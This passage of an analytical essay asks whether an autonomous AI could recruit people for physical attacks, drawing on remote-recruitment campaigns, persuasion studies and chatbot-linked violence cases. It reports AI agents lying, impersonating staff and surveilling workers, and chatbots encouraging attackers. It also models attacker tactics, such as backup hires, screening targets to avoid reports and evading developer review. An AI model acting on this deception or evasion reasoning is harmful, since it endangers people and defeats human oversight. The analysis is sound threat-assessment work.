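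Both agents sometimes lied or posed as people. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements and monitored employees. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence and invited applicants to in-person interviews that it could not attend. The impersonation suggests that an agent might get past a check that expects a human name on a form, though mistakes like the interview invitations could easily reveal that it is not a person.

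Other checks on Luna still worked. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary. Luna's employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, Luna describes approving orders and rota changes without asking anyone, but referring a broken checkout tool to its human board. A hostile agent would have no such board. It could set up a company with a person as the nominal owner, but that person would have to sign documents, deal with the tax office and answer awkward questions for as long as the business ran.

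### What an attacker could buy now

As of late 2026, an AI agent with money can hire a person in most large cities for short, cheap, unskilled tasks, such as photographing a building, holding a sign, buying an item from a shop or carrying a parcel across town. Andon Labs showed that an agent can also hire people for longer and more complicated work, but in that case a real company signed the lease and employed the staff.

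Few of the people involved in the attacks from 1995 to 2016 did jobs that an unwitting stranger could have done for $25. Liteplo says customers also post skilled tasks such as photography and security audits, but those are very different from months of laboratory work.

Errands also go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has an 80% chance of success. A plan that needs ten in a row would then succeed about 11% of the time. An agent can improve those odds by hiring a second person when the first fails to turn up, and with 100 applicants for every filled place, it would not run short of candidates. But it has to notice the failure first, and it cannot repeat a step that has to happen at a particular moment.

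A human attacker can run his own errands but might still prefer to hire a stranger, who would appear on the security cameras in his place. For an autonomous AI, hiring someone makes it possible to carry out physical tasks it could not do before, as long as the errand looks innocent and the payment clears.

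## Do strangers carry out attacks for paymasters they never meet?

AI agents that hire people on marketplaces have mostly given them harmless errands, so we can't tell from those errands whether a stranger would burn down a warehouse or shoot someone for an employer known only by a screen name. Russian and Iranian intelligence officers and Swedish drug gangs have already tried to recruit strangers for such attacks. They find people on Telegram and similar apps, text them instructions and promise to pay them, often in cryptocurrency.

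An AI agent could do all of that, so these campaigns are useful evidence of what an AI attacker might get people to do from a distance. The comparison is inexact because an AI would start without the recruiters' weapons, colleagues in other countries and reputation for violence, but could talk to far more people at once.

### Three campaigns

The table draws on three main sources. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers Russia. It updates a dataset that ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC. *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, on violence that gangs order online. The Iranian cases come from the Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy*, and the rates of pay for them come from The Jerusalem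 Post.

| | Russian sabotage in Europe | Violence ordered online in western Europe | Iranian plots using Israelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | February 2022 to February 2026 | April 2025 to June 2026 | 2013 to 2025 |
| Known cases | 151 incidents | At least 10 contract killings by minors, over 100 other crimes involving children | 31 plots |
| Known participants | 172 | Over 1,500, including organisers and associates | More than 45 |
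| Pay | A few hundred euros for most of those who travelled to do a job | Offers of €3,000 to €40,000 in Sweden | $50 for graffiti, up to $200,000 promised for preparing an assassination |
| Arrests or charges | No total | Nearly 300 arrests | 35 people indicted |
| Deaths | None in the cases ICCT describes | At least 10 | None |

About 95 percent of the people in the Russian dataset were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence. All but one acted at least partly for money, even those who sympathised with the Kremlin. Handlers often started recruits on small, badly paid tasks, then offered more money for more serious ones, in some cases involving arson or explosives. Russian-backed Telegram channels offered British residents £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Around nine in ten recruits worked with at least one other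 person, so few fit the popular image of a lone "disposable" agent.

The Swedish contracts involve more people. According to Europol, one person orders and funds the crime, another looks for recruits on gaming platforms and encrypted apps, and another arranges the weapon and transport. A teenager then carries out the shooting without knowing who hired him. In March 2025 a 16-year-old in Stockholm shot and killed the wrong person, a boy of the same age called Rio. The killer had a debt to pay off, and another teenager had let him into chat groups that advertised criminal jobs.

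Sweden's national police chief, Petra Lundh, said in a January 2026 speech (*Folk och försvar, den 11-13 januari 2026*) that police had suspected 127 children under 15 of involvement in murders or murder plans in the year to November. Fewer reached court. GDN Online quotes the justice minister's figure of 52 children under 15 in proceedings over murder or attempted murder in a year.

Iran's campaign to recruit Israelis grew fastest. The first major case came to light in September 2024 (Crissy, 2026, *Iran’s Israeli spy network*). The Jerusalem Post reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, counted five times as many Iranian recruitment plots in 2025 as in 2024. Many recruits began by painting graffiti or photographing military sites. Since mid-2024, handlers have also asked recruits to commit arson and murder, sometimes within nine days of first contact.

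### How severe were the results?

Of the three, only the gang contracts killed people regularly. The Jerusalem Post reports that the BBC has linked one Swedish network, Foxtrot, to about 35 murders since 2022. That is a lot for a criminal gang, but fewer than half the deaths in the Nice truck attack. Each contract normally targets one person with a gun or a grenade, so the gang has to keep placing new orders to kill more people.

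Russian recruits mostly set fires, damaged property or put up provocative graffiti. This may reflect what Russia wanted more than what its recruits could have done, since an attacker who wants to create fear and use up police time doesn't need to kill anyone. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), the illicit-finance researcher Kinga Redlowska points out that even failed attacks do both.

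But some of the Russian plots could have killed many people. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland to derail trains, and one train narrowly missed the damaged section. Polish authorities say that Russian military intelligence also planned attacks with drones carrying explosives, including during matches at the 2024 European football championship. One of the three railway attackers reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier bombing attempt, so that attack was not purely the work of strangers.

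The Iranian campaign is better evidence that hiring strangers remotely has limits, because Iran plainly wanted people killed and nobody was. Its targets included Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, a former defence minister and a former head of the Shin Bet. Israeli authorities say they stopped several of the murder plots only at the last minute, so not all the recruits were incompetent. But New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which relays an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, describes most of the detainees as "clueless" and reports that none had access to classified information. Mass online recruitment tends to attract people who need money quickly, and few of them have the skills or access to reach a guarded politician.

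A large supply of willing teenagers did not raise the number of killings in Sweden. Homicides fell in 2025 to their lowest level in over a decade, and shootings have more than halved since 2022, according to Internazionale's *Homicides in Sweden hit lowest level in over a decade in 2025* (2026). Police and politicians credit new methods and wider surveillance powers. Lundh said that children often can't handle a gun but can carry, place or throw a hand grenade, which helps explain why bombings and arson rose while shootings fell.

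### How often did police catch the recruits?

Nobody knows the true success rate, because every dataset leaves out the people police never identified. When the Russian dataset stood at 110 incidents, 89 had gone ahead and authorities had foiled 21, DW reports. That suggests a success rate of 81 percent. But European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. Both could be true, because fires are public, while agencies often keep foiled plots secret.

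Many saboteurs may also get away. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, more than twice ICCT's count for all of Europe over four years. German police rarely identified who was responsible. Some of the 320 may have been ordinary vandalism or accidents.

Police solve more of the shootings. "Most of these kids get caught, because they had no idea what they're doing," said Andy Kraag, who leads the Europol task force on such crimes. Officers found Rio's killer within an hour, a few hundred feet from the scene, with the gun still in his jacket. He was waiting for a taxi that someone had ordered for him.

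Israeli prosecutors had filed more than 60 espionage indictments by July 2026, according to Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026). Shalev (2026), writing for the Israeli site Mako, reported in October that courts had yet to decide the overwhelming majority of cases. One group spied undetected for about two years. The authorities found it only after it had moved on from spying on military bases to following a senior officer whom its handlers wanted dead.

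An arrest after the attack does the paymaster little harm. Lundh said that gangs almost never pay the children what they promised, and an arrest gives them one more excuse not to. This would suit an AI attacker that is short of money. It could promise €25,000 it doesn't have, and a recruit who is in prison, or who fears the gang, can't do much to collect. The trick would work less well on people who expect part of the money in advance or who talk to earlier recruits.

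Police have arrested more recruiters than attackers or people who give the orders. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the task force's first six months. Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) breaks them down into 84 recruiters, 63 people who carried out or planned to carry out attacks, 40 who helped with things like weapons, and 6 who gave the orders. A gang loses people when police arrest its recruiters, but recruiting is desk work, and an AI attacker doing it could replace a blocked account in minutes. Catherine De Bolle, Europol's former head, told Katersky and colleagues that AI was already helping criminal networks, though she did not describe any case in which an AI had recruited someone by itself.

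### What the recruiters had besides a phone

Johannes Natland, an 18-year-old Norwegian, flew to Manchester in March 2025 to kill someone for €25,000. A contact who called himself "Agent47" had described the job as easy. According to *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot*, an announcement by the Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales, Natland collected two handguns and ammunition from a wood in Huddersfield, sent his girlfriend a selfie with one of the guns, and told her he was going to kill someone. Armed police arrested him in his hotel room two days after he landed. Nobody has identified the intended victim.

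Messages were enough to make the agreement, but someone still had to get the guns and hide them in the wood. At least two other teenagers allegedly took part in the plot, and a Norwegian court sentenced one of them, aged 17, to 14 years for his role in recruiting Natland. An AI that had hired Natland would also have needed a gun supplier in Yorkshire, or a recruit who could find his own gun.

The other campaigns had similar support. Spanish police arrested a 21-year-old Swede who allegedly taught recruits to use the guns and explosives he supplied, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). Eleven Serbians accused of provocations against mosques and Jewish sites in France had reportedly trained for them in Serbia. After two attempts to burn equipment at a Lithuanian arms manufacturer, the state intelligence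 service that had hired the arsonists sent a Cuban citizen to look at the damage, apparently because it did not want to rely on their reports.

Threats also help stop recruits from backing out. Once Swedish children have given a gang their personal details, Lundh said, threats and debts make it hard for them to refuse a job they regret accepting. Iranian officials allegedly asked one Israeli businessman to intimidate other recruits who had failed to finish their tasks. An AI could send a threatening message to anyone, but people fear Foxtrot because it has killed people. An unknown AI would need somebody to carry out some of its threats before its messages frightened anyone as much.

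### Helpers who did not know

Most of the recruits in these campaigns knew they were doing something wrong. In 25 of the 31 Israeli plots, they knew or suspected that Iran was behind the work. Many of Russia's younger recruits did not know who the client was, but those who set fire to buildings knew they were committing arson. They fall between accomplices and unwitting intermediaries because they understood the act but not its purpose.

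Recruiters sometimes lie about an attack's purpose to attract a particular kind of recruit. After one hired arsonist failed to burn a house, Russian handlers offered a reward for the job in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there.

Entirely unwitting helpers are rarer. The best-known case is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died on the way to hospital. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said that men claiming to make prank videos had paid them to play tricks on strangers, and that they thought this was another prank. They had already played similar tricks on other people.

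Malaysian prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing. In 2019 the prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah and accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser offence, so no court made a final ruling on what either woman had known. If the women's account is true, a stranger can kill someone by hand, in public, without realising it.

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorry drivers had carried the cabins across Russia. They said they thought they were delivering ordinary prefabricated buildings, but they were speaking to Russian investigators and journalists and had strong reasons to deny any knowledge of the plan. The person who hired the drivers told them by phone where to stop. The roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft,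 while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around 10 were destroyed.

A state planned both operations and supplied the skilled people. Investigators and the United States hold North Korea responsible for Kim's death, though it denies involvement. Someone had to make one of the deadliest chemicals known and bring it to Malaysia. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia within hours of the attack. Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing its attack. Its agents assembled the cargo inside Russia and left before the attack, and trained pilots guided the drones remotely.

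The unwitting helpers did the simplest part of each plan. An AI agent with a bank account could hire a lorry driver or an amateur actress today, but it could not make VX or smuggle and assemble a hundred drones that way. Deception therefore means fewer people have to agree to an attack, but it does little to reduce the skill required. It also works only once per person, as the women and the drivers were all in custody soon afterwards, telling investigators about the people who had hired them.

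### Who is guilty if an AI did the hiring?

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook considers what would happen, mainly under English law, if an AI agent planned a crime and hired people to carry it out. He sets out three scenarios:

- A user gives the agent a lawful goal, such as making a lot of money, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it.
- The user is anonymous, so nobody can tell what he intended.
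- A user sets up a team of agents, which hire people in turn, and each person or agent knows only part of the plan.

Krook later adds a user who openly wants a crime and a group of users with no clear leader.

Under the innocent agent principle in English law, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime counts as the one who committed it. In an old case that Krook cites, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder.

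A hired worker who unknowingly carries one innocent-looking parcel would be in the wife's position. Krook imagines an AI agent that divides a terrorist attack into individually legal purchases and bookings. A worker who suspected the truth and chose not to ask might still be guilty, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

The principle moves the blame up the chain, which works as long as there is a guilty person at the top, but in an autonomous attack there may not be one. The AI is not a legal person and can't form criminal intent, the user never asked for a crime, and the developer can say nobody could have foreseen the attack. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines whose actions their makers can't predict.

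Krook considers whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of the five scenarios, which gives 20 possible outcomes. Only one party is clearly liable, the user who wanted the crime. In ten outcomes the party might be liable, depending on what they knew or how careless they were, and in nine they would not be. This count exaggerates the gap in liability, because the AI itself accounts for five of those nine and justice for a victim requires only one guilty party. There is hardly any gap for human-directed attacks, since a person who tells an agent to arrange a killing is guilty whether or not the hired workers understood what they were doing.

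Krook rejects the idea of punishing the AI, partly because an agent can copy itself or start again under a new account. He would instead:

- hold users and workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for dangers of AI agents that have become common knowledge;
- make it a crime to bypass a model's safety guardrails knowingly;
- judge developers by their company's systems and safety culture as a whole, and hold them strictly liable for harm to society at large.

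Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is responsible if it escapes. He also thinks courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care when an AI gives them orders, for example by questioning a request to accept a very large transfer of money.

These rules would not deter an AI that has no fear of prison, but they could change how its helpers behave. The proposal for workers might give people more reason to ask what a parcel is for before agreeing to carry it, but a worker who realised the truth too late would risk prosecution by calling the police. The San Diego man whose bank account a hijacker used might not have come forward if ignorance had been no defence. A law that protected workers who report promptly would avoid this problem.

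### A toy model of ten hires

The example of ten errands, each with an 80 percent chance of success, left out the risk that a worker raises the alarm. Suppose the errands are the steps of one plan, and each hire also has a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who stops the plan. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

Suppose also that all these events are independent, so that one worker's failure or phone call tells us nothing about any other's, and that doing the job well makes a worker neither more nor less likely to report it. If the attacker hires *k* people for every step, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

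(1 − 0.2^*k*)^10 × 0.95^(10*k*).

The first part is the chance that at least one worker succeeds at every step. The second is the chance that none of the 10*k* workers raises the alarm.

| Hires per step | Every step succeeds | Nobody raises the alarm | Both | Both, if workers succeed 95% of the time | Both, if only 1 in 100 raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 60% | **6%** | 36% | 10% |
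| 2 | 66% | 36% | **24%** | 35% | 54% |
| 3 | 92% | 21% | **20%** | 21% | 68% |
| 4 | 98% | 13% | **13%** | 13% | 66% |

With one hire per step, the plan usually fails because somebody doesn't do the job. A second hire per step makes it six times as likely that every step succeeds, which far outweighs the added risk of exposure. A third adds much less reliability, but ten more people know something about the plan, so its overall chance of success falls.

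The last two columns show what would change this. If the attacker could choose better workers, hiring one person per step would give the plan a 36 percent chance of success, and backups would no longer help. An AI might find such workers by testing people on small tasks first, as Russian handlers do. If people reported less often, the attacker could hire backups with less risk of an alarm, and the chance of success would rise to about two in three. If people reported more often, so that each hire had a 15 percent chance of raising an alarm, no number of backups would lift the chance of success above 3 percent.

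An attacker with time to spare would do better to hire a replacement only when a worker fails. That takes 1.25 hires per step on average, and the chance of finishing unnoticed rises to 53 percent with no limit on replacements. However, the attacker has to know when a step has failed, which may mean paying someone else to check.

The weakest assumption is that failures and alarms occur independently from one worker to the next. If two workers get the same wrong address, both fail, and the backup has increased exposure without helping the plan. Alarms are also likely to cluster, since one undercover officer in a Telegram group could report every job it advertises. For the same average number of alarms, clustering would leave more plans undisturbed than the table suggests, while the rest would each draw more alarms.

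The model also assumes that every alarm stops the plan, which understates the attacker's chance of success. Neighbours complained about smells from Aum Shinrikyo in 1993, but the complaints did not stop the group. Someone may report a suspicious parcel to a busy police officer who has no way to connect it with nine other errands in nine other towns.

The chance of success falls quickly as a plan gets longer, whatever the exact numbers. In the model, if each step takes one hire, a one-step attack has a 76 percent chance of going ahead unnoticed, a five-step attack 25 percent and a ten-step attack 6 percent. Nearly all the jobs that strangers have done for Russian, Iranian and Swedish paymasters were short, such as starting a fire, taking photographs or shooting one person.

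## Can an AI persuade people to become willing accomplices?

People will set a fire or shoot someone for pay from a person they never meet, but a plan that takes months needs people who know its purpose and keep working on it. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI could persuade many people to do this. He grants that an AI might trick gullible people into sending it money or confidential information, but co-conspirators would have to help for months or years and hide it from their friends and families. People trust old friends more than strangers, and a conversation in person tends to persuade them more than a phone call or an email, but an AI has no friends or family and cannot meet anyone in person.

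Lee was arguing against Nick Bostrom, who thought a superintelligent AI would have a "social manipulation superpower". Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Bostrom on the If Anyone Builds It website. They cite crime bosses who gave orders from prison and the users of GPT-4o, the flattering ChatGPT model that OpenAI turned off in August 2025.

The crime bosses are weak evidence, because they built their organisations before they went to prison. Their followers already knew them and feared what would happen if they disobeyed.

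GPT-4o is a better example. Its users grew attached to it even though it had not tried to win supporters, and when OpenAI withdrew it, they protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. But they were publicly asking for a product they enjoyed, at no risk to themselves, whereas an accomplice has to do something dangerous in secret for somebody else's purpose.

### Trust without meeting

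Fraud is stronger evidence against Lee's claim about trust. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court people by text for weeks or months, then steer them towards fake investments. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone they have never met.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could build this kind of trust. For a week, 22 people chatted with two partners, one human and one AI, after being told that both were human. At the end, 46 percent did what the AI asked, while 18 percent did what the human asked. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but participants also rated the AI as significantly more trustworthy than the human.

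Lee therefore seems wrong that people must meet in person to build trust. But a scam victim believes he is in love or getting rich, so he is closer to an unwitting intermediary than an accomplice. Someone who knows the plan is to kill people has a reason to stop trusting whoever proposed it.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Most experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

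A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans, including four world champion debaters and a team of professional fundraisers. The AI was more persuasive in every comparison, apparently because it could make far more claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The fundraisers also had to type, so the experiment does not test Lee's point that people are more persuasive face to face.

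Two other studies are closer to recruitment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted how many people signed a real petition with their name and email address. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave American voters a chatbot for everyday use over eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

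| What the researchers measured | People in the study | Contact with the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a political issue | 76,977 | About 9 minutes | 9 to 12 points out of 100 for leading models |
| Opinion, with human experts for comparison | 4,055 | About 14 minutes | 14 points, against 8 for elite debaters |
| Signing a real petition | 14,779 | About 7 minutes | 12.8 percentage points more signed in one experiment, 19.7 in another |
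| Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity | 2,888 | About 10 minutes | 21 pence more, against 7 pence for professional fundraisers |
| Support for a basic income, covert persuasion | 3,160 | 8 weeks | 1 percentage point |
| Support for a basic income, open persuasion | Same study | 1 conversation | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues' main measure, which combined three questions, also showed a roughly tenfold gap (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations). The covert chatbot failed mostly because basic income rarely came up in its conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40 percent of users still never saw one.

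An AI recruiting accomplices would face a worse version of the same difficulty. Conversations about the cost of living can lead naturally to basic income, but few conversations lead naturally to a violent plot. The AI would eventually have to ask openly, which is more persuasive but much easier to notice and report.

### From an opinion to a crime

None of these results comes close to showing that an AI can persuade someone to commit a serious crime. A shift of ten points might take a person from mild disagreement with a policy to mild agreement. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, and the participants were paid to take part in the conversation.

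The petition experiments also suggest that changing someone's mind and getting them to act are different skills. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 15 combinations of AI model and instructions and found no correlation between their effects on opinions and their effects on actions. Packing the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same is true of more serious acts, an AI recruiter would do better to look for people who already want to do harm than to convert people who don't.

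Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI could keep talking to an accomplice, though, and nobody has tested months of open persuasion by a trusted companion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that moral judgements had shifted even further two weeks after a short chat, but the experiment had only 53 participants.

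More capable models may not be much more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, and the way developers fine-tuned a model could matter more than its size. That gain is modest compared with expectations of superhuman manipulation, but the experiments tested short political chats with models that were far from superintelligent.

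Researchers cannot ethically test whether an AI can recruit someone for a murder. The remaining evidence comes from people who talked to chatbots before they attacked someone, or tried to.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old in a metal mask, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was holding a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He dropped the weapon when the officer told him to. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the fullest account of what led up to this, drawing on Chail's journal, his chat messages and six days of psychiatric evidence.

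Chail had visited Amritsar with his family in 2018 and was angry about the 1919 massacre there, under British rule. He told a psychiatrist that he decided early in 2021 to avenge it by killing the Queen. That spring he applied for jobs in the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family. By September he was searching online for where the royals spent Christmas, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November.

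He joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, on 2 December and named his companion Sarai. Within three days he had told the chatbot that he was an assassin. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes its reply as "I'm impressed." When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied that this was "very wise". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai replied that this would be all right.

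But Sarai also discouraged him. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die, she told him that she wanted to prevent it and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve she said she would never let him die, but then agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told police that he came out of hiding in the castle grounds and approached the officer because he remembered what she had said about living. The judge accepted that he gave up his plan for this reason.

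The psychiatrists disagreed about how ill Chail was, but two of them thought the chatbot had probably strengthened his resolve. One said that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's expert, who did not think Chail was psychotic, said its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Joshua Krook writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the judge found this to be part of the reason for the crime, but the judge's remarks attribute this view to the psychiatrists. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas and believed he was talking to an angel through the app, but that the idea of killing the Queen "pre-dated" his illness. The idea also predated Sarai by most of a year. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

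Chail's case goes against part of what Lee says about loyalty. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai. He kept his deadly plan from his family but shared it with this AI, which he had known for three days. If a human friend had answered him as Sarai did, English law might well have treated that friend as an accessory. Krook cites a 1997 appeal in which the court said that replying "oh goody" to a man who plans to kill his wife would be enough to count as encouragement.

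But Chail was a poor accomplice for anyone. He chose the target and the method himself, sent a video announcing the attack to about thirty people from the castle grounds, and surrendered four minutes later.

### Lawsuits over later attacks

The later cases are mostly allegations in lawsuits that no court has decided. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in September that 30 new suits concerned a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), chat logs quoted in a court filing show ChatGPT helping the teenage attacker avoid detection. The plaintiffs also say OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer her account to the police. OpenAI says its reviewers did not see "credible and imminent planning", according to EconoTimes'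 *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

A survivor of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). In a case over the same shooting, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

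In these cases, the attackers allegedly used ChatGPT for help or encouragement with violence they were already considering. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a North Carolina lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing, then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him. If that is accurate, the chatbot helped create the motive as well as the plan. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a lawsuit with a similar allegation, that ChatGPT stoked an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she took her own life.

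It is very hard to show that a chatbot created a person's intention. Someone who is becoming psychotic may bring a delusion to the conversation, and a chatbot that agrees with everything will repeat it more confidently. Lawsuits also select the messages that help the plaintiff. Nobody outside the companies can count the people who told a chatbot about a violent plan and dropped it after the chatbot objected.

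A chatbot can make an attack by a human more likely merely by encouraging an intention he already has. An autonomous AI needs someone to carry out its own plan, against its target and at the right time, which may require creating the intention. The chatbot did not choose the target for a purpose of its own in any of these cases. An autonomous AI could still search for people whose aims already overlap with its own, which fits the finding that persuasion produces action mainly among existing supporters.

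### Crowds that came to an event

AI agents have had some success in bringing people together for harmless reasons. In 2025, agents in the AI Village held a story event in a San Francisco park. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that the agents spent 33 days on the project and lost some of that time to a 93-person mailing list that one agent had made up. It also reports that the other agents tended to believe such inventions and save them to memory as facts. An AI recruiter with this weakness might count on accomplices who did not exist.

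More people agreed to come to the Village's 2026 event, but only about one in five turned up. They had accepted by clicking a button on an invitation, and attending would have taken only an evening. An attacker should expect many more people to drop out between agreeing to do something illegal and doing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that involved a much larger crowd. On 31 October 2024, thousands of people lined a route through central Dublin for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. In *Thousands go to fake AI-invented Dublin Halloween parade*, Walfisz (2024) blamed a website in Pakistan that published AI-generated news.

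The website's owner gave a different account, saying that AI had been "10 per cent or 20 per cent" involved and that people had done the rest, according to The Irish Post. He told the BBC that a human writer had used details of a previous year's event without realising that it was not happening again, an explanation Irish America (2024) also reports. He had an obvious interest in playing down his site's use of AI, but his explanation is plausible, and there is no good evidence that a language model invented the parade.

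The Dublin crowd shows that a false announcement on an obscure website can draw thousands of people, whoever writes it. They came expecting to enjoy themselves and went home when nothing happened. The incident is evidence about deception and has no bearing on whether an AI can recruit willing accomplices.

### Many approaches, many reports

An AI could make up for a low success rate by approaching many people. If one person in 100,000 would agree to help with an attack, ten million approaches would find 100 accomplices. But some of the others would report the request, and if one in 1,000 did, the same ten million approaches would produce 10,000 reports.

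Approaching more people does not improve this ratio. Suppose the AI contacts people one at a time, and each has a chance *a* of agreeing and a chance *r* of reporting it. People who simply ignore the message change nothing, so the chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports is

*a* / (*a* + *r*).

With the invented figures above, that is about 1 percent, however many millions of people the AI can reach.

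Choosing targets carefully helps an AI more than contacting more people. Romance scammers start with harmless small talk and drop anyone who seems unpromising, so most of the people they contact have nothing to report. Gressel and colleagues found that three popular safety filters caught none of the romance-baiting conversations they tested, because friendly messages look innocent. Suppose an AI screened people this way, and of those it finally asked, one in 50 agreed and one in ten reported it. Its chance of finding an accomplice before the first report would rise to about 17 percent, but its chance of finding three would still be only about half a percent.

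Like the earlier toy model of errands, this is pessimistic for the attacker because it assumes that every report ends the plot. Police might well ignore a report of a strange message from an unknown account, since it looks like spam.

Companion chatbots could also let the potential accomplice make the approach, as Chail did when he told Sarai, unprompted, that he wanted to kill someone. A user who has confessed to a plan is unlikely to report the conversation, and a popular chatbot might receive many such confessions. But its developer may also be able to read them, as OpenAI's reviewers apparently did in the Tumbler Ridge case. An AI that had escaped to other computers could avoid those reviewers, but it would lose its existing users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it would then have to get past the identity checks that control access to many platforms.

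No published study measures either *a* or *r* for a serious crime. The 46 percent in the romance experiment is the share of a tiny group who granted a request they thought came from a human friend, and the petition figures describe a lawful act. The court cases involve a handful of attackers but don't show how many other users might have become attackers. AI companies could fill part of this gap by publishing how many users disclose violent plans, how their models respond, and how often reviewers alert the police. Researchers could also safely get a rough value for *r* by measuring how often people report a suspicious but harmless request from a stranger online.

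## What physical work can robots do without people?

An AI attacker that could use robots for all its physical work would not need human helpers, who might get suspicious or tell someone. But in late 2026, most robots do one kind of job in one kind of place, and people set them up, load them and repair them.

### The machines in use

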